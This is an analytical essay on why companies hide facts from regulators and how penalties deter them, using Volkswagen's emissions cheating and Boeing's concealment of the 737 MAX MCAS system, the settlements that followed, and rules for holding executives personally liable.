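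Volkswagen sold about 8 million rigged cars in Europe, nearly 14 times the 580,000 it sold in the United States. By February 2018 no European government had fined it, and it had offered European customers no compensation. Parloff expected penalties of perhaps hundreds of millions of euros, but in 2018 and 2019 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion and its sister brands Audi and Porsche €800 million and €535 million. These fines come to about €290 per European car, much the same as the old American settlements, while the American total comes to about $43,000 per car.

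Compensation, recalls and legal fees narrow the gap but don't close it. The $25 billion paid in the United States was worth about €21 billion at early 2018 exchange rates, or about €36,000 per car. Subtracting that from Volkswagen's 2025 estimate of more than €30 billion leaves roughly €9 billion for the rest of the world. Even if Volkswagen had spent all of the remainder on its European cars, it would have spent only about €1,100 per car.

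The comparison is useful because the same events exposed the cars on both continents. Volkswagen admitted the American cheating in September 2015 and revealed within days that some 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The odds of detection were almost the same for both groups, but the penalty per car was roughly 30 times as high in the United States. At Storbeck's figure of €400 a car, Volkswagen saved at most €3.2 billion in Europe. The German fines of €2.3 billion would not have offset a saving that large even if detection had been certain, though the true saving was probably smaller because European limits were looser.

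Parloff traced much of the difference to German law. Germany has no criminal liability for corporations and had no law against lying to regulators. German consumers could not bring class actions, lawyers could not work for a share of the winnings, and customers who lost had to pay part of the other side's costs. Volkswagen also argued that its software was legal outside North America. Germany's vehicle authority rejected that argument in December 2015, but it approved software fixes instead of requiring new hardware.

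According to Parloff, national regulators in Europe were also reluctant to handicap their own carmakers because they suspected neighbouring countries of tolerating the same tricks. Later tests showed that cheating on diesel emissions was widespread in Europe, and that Volkswagen's cars there polluted no more than its competitors' did.

Companies may risk less by breaking a rule together than by breaking it alone. In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three German carmakers that colluded to make their emissions controls less effective. Using a model of the European car industry from 2007 to 2018, they estimated that colluding substantially lowered the carmakers' expected penalties. One plausible reason is that regulators notice a car that pollutes far more than its rivals, and find it harder to punish a whole industry. In the American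 road tests, Volkswagen's cars stood out because the BMW tested alongside them did well.

### Tighter limits and weak monitoring

Stricter rules can make cheating more attractive because they raise the cost of compliance, and so the gain from concealment, without changing the chance of detection or the penalty. Sunil Chopra and Kejia Hu, then a professor and a doctoral student at Northwestern University, looked for this effect in a 2016 working paper, which Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen’s Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) summarizes.

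Their data came from roadside sensors that measured the exhaust of 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012, while the European Union repeatedly tightened its emissions limits. In their model, each 1% tightening raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. Strong competition also raised it, but tightening had almost twice the effect of the two measures of competition combined. Carmakers tended to meet the limits on expensive cars, where the profit margin covered the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about lost acceleration.

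After the scandal, the European Union doubled the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Chopra and Hu estimated that this would reduce misconduct by 9% to 11% in the short term. But a looser limit also makes some previously illegal pollution legal, so less misconduct may not mean cleaner air. Sensors also measure what a car emits, but not why. A car that passed an honest laboratory test could still pollute more on a steep road or in cold weather, so some of what is classified as misconduct in the model may have involved no deception.

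Chopra did not think the pressure excused Volkswagen, which he believed had spotted a weakness in the monitoring and exploited it. He advised improving monitoring before tightening limits again. American regulators had already changed their monitoring. On 25 September 2015, a week after the scandal broke, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would screen cars for cheating software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency and its Californian counterpart began testing cars in real-world driving patterns, and the Global Fuel Economy Initiative credits these tests with exposing the software in Audi's larger 2016 models.

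## Boeing 737 MAX: concealment exposed by accidents, and a penalty settled by negotiation

Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. Nobody outside Boeing ran a comparable test on the 737 MAX, and the information Boeing had hidden came out because two of the aircraft crashed. The crashes cost the company roughly 80 times what prosecutors thought it had saved by hiding it. Boeing negotiated its criminal fines, which were only a small part of that cost.

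### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX in response to a more fuel-efficient model from its European rival Airbus, as Yamat and Stengle (2025) explain in *Boeing won’t face a criminal conspiracy charge over two 737 Max jetliner*. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make it unstable in some steep manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

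MCAS read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from a sensor on the fuselage. If the angle was too steep, the software automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors but MCAS relied on one, so a faulty reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

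On 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, it activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

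### What the regulator was not told

A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need before they switch to a new model. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator training. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

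The first version of MCAS worked only in high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots would almost never fly. In March 2016 the two managers in charge of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS also work at low speed and move the stabilizer further. Hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally decided that pilots would not need simulator training, and the course it eventually approved took about two hours.

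The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request about the manual, and the pilot may not have known about the redesign when he made the request. But Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of it around November 2016 and kept the information from the FAA's training group, so what may have begun as an honest mistake became concealment. The group deleted MCAS from its final report on the MAX, and airlines' manuals and training courses also left it out. Poor communication between FAA offices made it easier to mislead the training group.

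In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots could respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that it had no duty to share those documents. If that is right, the omission was not concealment in the sense used here, although pilots probably needed this fact as much as any other.

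### What Boeing saved

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, that gave Boeing a direct financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement. If the FAA required simulator training, Boeing would owe Southwest at least $1 million per aircraft. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option. Boeing had also agreed to reimburse Southwest for the direct cost of any training beyond ten hours.

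In the 2021 settlement, prosecutors put Boeing's gain at $243.6 million, which is within that range, based on the company's own assessment of what simulator training would have cost.

Neither figure includes the orders Boeing might have lost. In a July 2014 press release, two years before the FAA decided whether to require simulator training, Boeing advertised the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without it. In February 2015 the chief technical pilot warned senior managers that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were so few simulators.

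In 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators and nearly 10,000 pilots. If each simulator ran 20 hours a day and trained two pilots in a four-hour session, training them all would have taken about 11 months. An airline facing that delay might have asked for a larger discount or bought from Airbus.

### What Boeing lost

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the second crash. In January 2020, before the pandemic cut demand for aircraft, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. The table adds the criminal fines and the funds for victims' families that Boeing agreed to in 2021 and 2025.

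| Cost to Boeing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fines | $487 million |
| Funds for victims' families in the criminal settlements | $945 million |
| Compensation and concessions to airlines | $8.3 billion |
| Higher costs of building aircraft | $10.3 billion |
| Total | $20.0 billion |

The 2021 settlement required Boeing to pay airlines $1.77 billion, which is included in the table's $8.3 billion. That total leaves out cancelled orders and Boeing's private settlements with families. Civil claims may also add to it. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that a third federal jury was due to consider damages for the Ethiopian crash. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are also suing, claiming that Boeing misled them about the MAX's safety.

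The break-even detection probability depends heavily on which of these losses count as part of the penalty. The table gives this probability for the prosecutors' estimate of the gain and for the largest possible Southwest rebate.

| Losses included in the penalty | Penalty | Break-even p, gain of $243.6 million | Break-even p, gain of $391 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 fine only | $244 million | 100% | none: concealment always pays |
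| Both fines | $487 million | 50% | 80% |
| Both fines and the families' funds | $1.43 billion | 17% | 27% |
| All losses in the previous table | $20.0 billion | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The fines alone would have deterred Boeing only if it had put the chance of detection at one in two or higher. Given the full cost, concealment would not have been worth the risk even at a chance of one in fifty.

### An accident as the means of detection

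Volkswagen's cheating came to light without a visible injury, but in Boeing's case detection depended on the harm itself. If h is the chance that a hidden defect causes an accident, and a is the chance that investigators then trace the accident to what the company hid, the detection probability is roughly

p = h × a

A manager who believes a product is safe will also expect little penalty for hiding a technical fact about it. Suppose a Boeing manager had put the chance of an MCAS crash at one in 200 over the life of the programme. Even if investigators were certain to find the cause, the expected penalty would have been $100 million, less than half of the gain. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize and correct an MCAS failure quickly, and a manager who shared that assumption would have put the chance of a crash well below one in 200. The ten-second test was evidence against the assumption,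 but Boeing appears to have discounted it.

The chance a was also below 100%. The Lion Air aircraft had a miscalibrated sensor, the airline had a poor safety record, and both Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the pilots. In February 2019 a senior FAA official told the committee's leaders that the crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash.

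The problem could have been found before the Lion Air crash. The day before, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down on its flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. After landing, the captain logged several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the stabilizer. He would have had more reason to do so if Boeing had disclosed MCAS in its manual.

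The FAA also delegates part of its certification work to Boeing employees who are supposed to represent the regulator. At least four of them knew of the ten-second result, and none reported it to the FAA. Such employees can make it more likely that a company's problems are found without an accident, but only if they are willing to report them.

A penalty that depends on an accident gives a company more reason to prevent the accident than to disclose the hidden fact. Suppose a second sensor would have cut the chance of a crash from 5% to 0.1%. With a $20 billion penalty, Boeing's expected loss would have fallen from $1 billion to $20 million even if it told the FAA nothing. The public would benefit greatly, but pilots would still not know about software that could take control of the stabilizer. If a company underestimates the danger, it may fail to prevent the accident, and the concealment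 would then be detected only after people had died.

### The criminal case, 2021 to 2026

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspended the case for three years while Boeing paid and reformed. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of this was compensation to airlines, for which it had already set money aside. The agreement therefore added about $744 million to its costs.

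The department had not consulted the victims' families, although a 2004 law gives crime victims the right to confer with prosecutors. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw the case in Texas, ruled that the law covered the families because Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed them. He found that the department had violated their rights but that he had no power to change the agreement. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that it was too early to intervene.

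On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. On 14 May the US Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. Its formal reason was that Boeing had failed to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

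In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve probation. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December, in part because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of independent monitor. On 29 May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

News reports valued the new agreement at $1.1 billion. eTurboNews' *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal* reports a fine of $243.6 million and a payment to families of $444.5 million. Boeing must spend the rest on its own safety, quality and compliance programmes. The table separates the new commitments from those of 2021.

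| | 2021 agreement | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Spending on safety, quality and compliance | no fixed sum | $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

The Justice Department described the 2025 fine of $487.2 million as the maximum the law allowed. Boeing got credit for the half it had paid in 2021, so the new fine was $243.6 million, less than a quarter of the settlement's headline total. The new money for families comes to about $1.3 million for each person who died. The spending on safety and compliance is harder to count as a penalty, because Boeing keeps any benefit it brings and might have spent some of the money anyway.

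### The government's reasons and the judge's reply

The Justice Department argued that the agreement secured meaningful accountability, brought immediate benefits to the public and ended a case whose outcome was uncertain. Boeing would pay the maximum fine and more compensation, and had made progress on compliance. The department said a trial might end in acquittal, as it had for one of the technical pilots, and Boeing might contest whether it had breached the 2021 agreement.

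Judge O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 but rejected much of this reasoning. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the claim of litigation risk "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission of every element of the charge, and the 2021 agreement left it entirely to the government to decide whether Boeing had breached it.

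The judge was most concerned about oversight. A year earlier, the government had insisted that Boeing could not reform itself and needed an independent monitor, but now it was willing to let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. He concluded that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

He granted the dismissal even though he thought the deal was bad, because precedent allowed him to refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or failed in their duties to victims. In earlier cases, bad faith had included taking a bribe and dropping a charge to gain a tactical advantage.

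The department said that relatives of 110 victims either supported a settlement before trial or did not oppose it, while nearly 100 families opposed the agreement, Yamat and Stengle report. Opponents argued that the agreement exempted Boeing from independent monitoring, that the fine was below the true maximum and that the compensation let the company buy its way out of a conviction. They also argued that the time limit for the charge had passed, so the government could not bring it again if Boeing broke its promises.

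Thirty-one families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The three judges held that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to confer, and that the government could still refile the charge if Boeing breached the new agreement. They also said they had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest.

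The judges held that Boeing's breach had released the government from the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to set aside, and they did not consider the merits of the families' challenge. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the court had told the families in 2023 that they were too early and in 2026 that they were too late. He is an advocate, but his description of the sequence is accurate. The violation Judge O'Connor found in 2022 never led to a remedy.

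Boeing and the government opposed a rehearing by the full Fifth Circuit, which had refused one by 26 May 2026, according to Curley (2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families could then appeal only to the Supreme Court.

### What penalty other companies should expect

How much the settlement reduced the penalty depends on whether the legal maximum was twice the gain or twice the loss. The department used the gain, which gave the $487.2 million maximum. If that was right, a trial could not have produced a larger fine, and the government gave up a conviction, probation and an independent monitor. A conviction might have cost Boeing more than the fine, because it could have put its government contracts at risk.

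If prosecutors had based the maximum fine on the loss of life, it would have been about $6.9 billion, 14 times what Boeing paid. This assumes a loss of about $3.5 billion, valuing each death at $10 million, roughly the figure American transport officials used at the time. The families asked for more than $24 billion. Judge O'Connor had already found that the conspiracy directly harmed them, but to raise the maximum fine prosecutors would probably have had to prove the loss to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The risk of failing to do so was a better reason to settle than the risk of acquittal, given Boeing's signed admission.

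The 2021 agreement exposed Boeing to prosecution if it broke its promises. Boeing did break them, but it was not convicted. Instead, it received a second fine equal to the first and had to pay more money to the families. Another company that signs such an agreement could reasonably doubt that breaking it would lead to trial.

The judge also contributed to this outcome by rejecting the guilty plea that prosecutors had negotiated, partly because Boeing had a say in choosing the monitor. The agreement that replaced the plea required no independent monitor, and he had no power to block it. A court that can refuse a guilty plea but not a dismissal may push prosecutors towards dismissal, even when the judge wants stricter oversight.

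Boeing's largest losses followed from the crashes and the grounding, and it would probably have suffered many of them even if it had told the FAA everything and the aircraft had still crashed. Its total losses therefore overstate the financial incentive to disclose. A company that hides a fact and causes no visible disaster should expect to lose much less.

Boeing had included an alert on the MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 it found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. It postponed the repair until 2020 and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

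The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but Boeing had a duty to provide it because it was part of the design the agency had approved. The House committee found that, as of September 2020, the FAA had taken no action against Boeing over the alert. A company that expects similar treatment would estimate the penalty for hiding such a fault at close to zero, unless the fault contributes to an accident.

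## Executive liability: punishing the people who decide

Boeing's shareholders bore nearly all of the $20 billion that the 737 MAX cost the company. The people who decided what to tell the FAA had their own pay and careers to think about, and a penalty that devastates a company may barely affect them. Managers collect bonuses while the facts stay hidden, and many will have left before the company pays for hiding them.

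### The manager's own calculation

A manager who cares only about money conceals a fact when

g > qf

where g is the manager's private gain from concealment, such as a bonus or a promotion. The private loss f is everything the manager stands to lose personally, including the job, unpaid bonuses, fines and whatever sum the manager would give to stay out of prison. The manager's own estimate of the chance of personal punishment is q. It is usually lower than the company's detection probability p, because investigators can expose a company without identifying who was responsible. If s is the chance that punishment reaches the manager once the authorities have caught the company, then q = p × s.

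In the following example, the company has a 10% chance of being caught, and the manager has a 20% chance of being personally punished if it is, so the manager's overall chance of punishment, q, is 2%.

| | Company | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from concealment | $100 million | $3 million |
| Chance of punishment | 10% | 2% |
| Loss if punished | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $200 million | $0.2 million |
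| Average result of concealment | loses $100 million | gains $2.8 million |

Doubling the company's penalty to $4 billion doesn't change what the manager expects to gain or lose. Better detection doesn't solve the problem either, because even if the company were certain to be caught, the manager would expect to lose only $2 million, less than the $3 million gain.

Paying managers in shares links their payoff to the company's, but only weakly. If a manager had to keep $20 million of shares for many years, and the penalty cut their value by 20%, the manager would lose $4 million, or $400,000 on average at a 10% chance of detection. Shares also increase the manager's gain from hiding the fact, because the secret raises the share price.

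Shareholders could write tougher penalties into managers' contracts, so the state needs a reason to impose its own. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues that a company cannot punish its employees severely enough. Employees it dismisses may find other work, and if it sues them, it can collect only the assets it can find. The state can collect more because it can jail people who do not pay.

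In their example, an employee can take care at a personal cost of $2,000, which cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. After an accident the company can withhold only the employee's wage of about $32,300. A careful employee ends up with $30,000 on average and a careless one with about $31,000, so the employee takes no care. If the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, and the wage rises to $33,333 to make up for the risk, a careless employee ends up with only $28,000 on average, so the employee takes care. The company benefits from the fine because its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 despite the higher wage.

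The company in Polinsky and Shavell's model wants to prevent accidents, but a board that profits from a secret does not want to punish the manager who kept it, so public punishment matters more in that case.

The fine needed to deter a manager can easily exceed the manager's wealth. At a 2% chance of punishment, deterring the manager in the table would take a loss of $150 million. Coffee pointed out that prison gets round this limit for individuals, though not for companies. But prison can't make up for a very low chance of punishment. If the manager would give $5 million to avoid each year in prison, a $150 million loss is equivalent to 30 years. If the manager were always punished when the company was caught, the chance of punishment would be 10%, and six years would be enough. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how easily prosecutors can connect a hidden fact to a particular person.

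### What prosecutors must prove

American prosecutors usually charge people who deceive a regulator with conspiracy or fraud. Conspiracy to defraud the United States carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that at least two people agreed to obstruct the government's work by deceit, that the defendant knowingly joined them, and that one of them did something to carry out the plan. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, but prosecutors must prove a deliberate scheme to obtain money or property through important falsehoods, using electronic communications. A pilot or engineer who misleads a safety regulator may not obviously be trying to obtain either. For both offences, knowledge and intent are usually the hardest things to prove.

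The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, tries to make it harder for executives to plead ignorance. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. They must also confirm that the company has procedures for bringing important information to them. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under the Act's criminal provision faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful. Prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was deficient, but not that the executive wrote the false passage. The certificate covers only reports to investors, so it applies to a lie told to a safety regulator only if the lie makes one of those reports misleading.

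Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which courts have applied mainly to American food and drug law, an officer can be guilty of a minor offence without knowing about the violation. Prosecutors must show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rodents in a warehouse. Some judges have since imposed harsher sentences. In 2015, one sentenced two egg company executives to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, though prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

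Clawbacks, which make executives return pay, can also apply without proof of personal guilt. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC can recover a year's bonuses and share-sale profits from the chief executive and chief financial officer if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. A 2022 SEC rule requires listed companies to recover excess bonuses from their executives for the three years before a correction, even if nobody misbehaved. However, both rules apply only if the accounts were wrong, so leaving a flight-control system out of a pilots' manual would probably trigger neither.

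The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but repealed that provision before it took effect. In the example's terms, the regime raises s, because investigators know from the start who was responsible. Few other industries have anything similar, and the fines in California's SB 53 fall on AI developers, not their executives.

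### Volkswagen: prison in America, delay in Germany

Much of an executive's risk in the Volkswagen case depended on where he travelled. In 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a former head of the company's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years. Both had pleaded guilty. The authorities had arrested Schmidt while he was on holiday in Florida. The United States also charged Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, but he stayed in Germany, which does not typically extradite its citizens to face American courts, according to TRT World's *Former Volkswagen boss charged over emissions fraud*.

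The regional court in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, opened its first major fraud trial over the scandal in September 2021 and convicted four former managers in May 2025. According to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*, a Czech news report, one received four and a half years in prison and another two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. All four appealed. The verdicts were still not final in late November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, a German agency report.

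The highest-ranking executive convicted in the Volkswagen diesel scandal is Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi. In June 2023 he received a suspended sentence and a fine in a deal under which he admitted fraud (Fortune, 2024). The sentence was one year and nine months, with a payment of €1.1 million, and it is final, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The court found that Stadler must have known by July 2016 that Audi's emissions figures might be false, but let sales of the cars continue until early 2018. His conviction therefore concerns what he did after the scandal broke and does not establish what he knew when the cheating began.

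Winterkorn's trial opened in September 2024, but an accident interrupted it after a few days. On 1 July 2025 the court provisionally ended the proceedings because he was too ill to stand trial, and said they could resume if he recovered, according to AP's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). The trial had not resumed by late November 2026. Winterkorn denies criminal responsibility. In a separate case, Berlin prosecutors charged him in 2021 with lying to the German parliament by saying he had learned of the software only in September 2015. They alleged he had known since May of that year, according to TRT World's *German prosecutors charge former Volkswagen CEO with false testimony*.

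Several other trials are still running. Two former Audi board members, Ulrich Hackenberg and Stefan Knirsch, went on trial in Munich early in 2026 alongside two engineers. In Braunschweig, the fifth and probably last fraud trial opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants and hearings scheduled until December 2028. The alleged offences date back to November 2006, so a verdict could come 22 years after the first one.

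Prosecutors dropped their cases against eight of the eleven suspects in the fourth Braunschweig case in return for payments, according to dpa's *VW-Dieselskandal*. A former head of Volkswagen's American business reportedly paid €48,500. Such a payment is not a finding of guilt, but a manager could reasonably consider it a small price for ending a criminal case.

Volkswagen also sought damages from its former executives. Winterkorn agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million for failing to clear up the use of the software fully and quickly, and Stadler agreed to pay €4.1 million. Insurers were to provide €270 million of the roughly €288 million total. Based on figures in ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, Winterkorn's contribution was about 9% of the €120 million he reportedly earned before tax as chief executive.

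Even this settlement could still be overturned. In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurers' part of it, because Volkswagen had not told them that the deal freed most other executives from liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). In June 2026 shareholders approved a new version worth €277.7 million and confirmed Winterkorn's settlement. An investors' association has challenged both votes, arguing that Volkswagen should find out and disclose what Winterkorn owns so that shareholders can judge whether €11.2 million is enough.

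### Boeing: one defendant

By his trial in March 2022, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only Boeing employee who had been criminally charged over the aircraft, according to Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*. Prosecutors alleged that he knowingly kept the change to MCAS from the FAA's training group and so helped Boeing obtain tens of millions of dollars from airlines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* lists four counts of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, and two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts.

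The main dispute was over what Forkner knew. His lawyers argued that he had not learned of the change and that the FAA already knew about it, according to their presentation, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022). They also called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame, Koenig reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (2022). The jury acquitted him of all four wire fraud counts after less than two hours, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*. One juror suggested that the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

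Boeing had admitted the charge against it a year earlier, which suspended its prosecution, but a company's admission does not bind an employee. Forkner could have gone to prison, so he had far more reason to contest the facts than Boeing did. The alleged gain went to Boeing, so if prosecutors' account was right, a bonus is unlikely to explain what he did.

Boeing's senior executives fared better than its shareholders. In the 2021 agreement, the Justice Department accepted that senior management had not facilitated the deception. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he agreed to pay $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that he had misled investors about the MAX after the crashes. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

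### How often managers pay

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, tracked all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of them had been fired. Managers were more likely to be fired when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

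These figures describe people the authorities had already identified, so they are good evidence that the private loss f can be large but little evidence of q, the chance of facing it.

Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, studied a wider group over a later period. Their sample was 499 managers in cases of serious accounting misconduct between 2003 and 2015, drawn from SEC actions, shareholder lawsuits and corrected accounts. Only 39% lost their jobs, and 64% of those found another, usually at a small private company. The researchers then added up each manager's gains from bonuses, share sales and rising share prices, and subtracted lost earnings, fines and the fall in the value of the manager's shares.

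The average manager gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million when it came to light, but 25.9% still came out ahead. The proportion was 32% among managers whose companies had only corrected their accounts, compared with one manager in 37 in the SEC cases. This suggests that a regulator's involvement matters a great deal, though the SEC may also choose the worst cases.

Dividing the average gain by the average loss gives a break-even detection probability of about 38%, slightly above the one-in-three chance that Dyck and colleagues estimated for large companies. Amiram and colleagues also calculated that if the 499 had known their own gains and losses in advance, about 55% would have expected to profit at a 25% chance of detection, and 78% at a 5% chance.

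These estimates probably exaggerate how often misconduct pays. The researchers left out people under criminal investigation, so the losses include no prison sentences. They also counted paper gains on shares that managers never sold. Without these gains, the proportion of managers who came out ahead falls from 25.9% to 14.2%. Courts had dismissed nearly half of the lawsuits, and when a company corrected its accounts, the researchers assumed that its chief executive and chief financial officer were responsible. Some of the "perpetrators" may therefore have done nothing wrong, which would also explain why they kept their jobs. None of the cases involved hiding a technical fact from a safety regulator, and a falling share price might punish managers less reliably in such cases.

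### Objections to personal liability

Prosecutors may make a scapegoat of whoever left the clearest written evidence, often an engineer or a middle manager. Forkner's lawyers and the managers convicted in Braunschweig both made this complaint. Companies have reason to encourage scapegoating, since blaming a few employees can protect everyone above them. However, junior defendants can also help prosecutors reach their superiors. Coffee noted that defendants have an incentive to implicate one another in return for lighter sentences, and cited a former general counsel of the conglomerate Gulf and Western who received probation for testifying against the company. Deals can also protect managers at shareholders' expense. In a 1980 case Coffee cited, a company tentatively agreed to plead guilty if prosecutors dropped the charges against individuals, but its founder rejected the deal.

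Liability based on a person's position protects better against scapegoating, because executives cannot easily shift their written responsibilities onto a subordinate. It works less well when a decision is split among many people and nobody's job covers all of it.

If executives can be guilty of hiding a fact only when they know it, they have a reason not to ask about it. American courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed the fact was probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who just never asks is usually safe. Laws that punish a failure to supervise close this gap, but they may also punish executives whose subordinates deceived them.

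A more targeted remedy would extend signed certificates to technical submissions. Executives who had to certify to a regulator that a safety report omitted no important test result would have to ask the engineers for the results. They would probably ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates first. This would spread some of the blame downwards, but the signatures would also show who knew what, which prosecutors could not establish in Forkner's case.

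**Indemnity and insurance.** A fine does not deter a manager if somebody else pays it. Delaware allows companies to reimburse managers who acted in good faith, and directors' and officers' insurance commonly covers settlements reached before a court has established fraud. Insurers were to pay about 94% of the money in Volkswagen's 2021 settlement. Amiram and colleagues assumed that companies or their insurers paid the full cost of shareholder settlements.

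Legislators can ban reimbursement, as the SEC's clawback rule does, and nobody can insure against prison. A company could still offer higher pay to make up for the risk, but this preserves the deterrent. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the employee keeps the extra wage if there is no accident and still loses $100,000 if there is one. Reimbursement weakens the incentive because it is paid only when the manager is punished.

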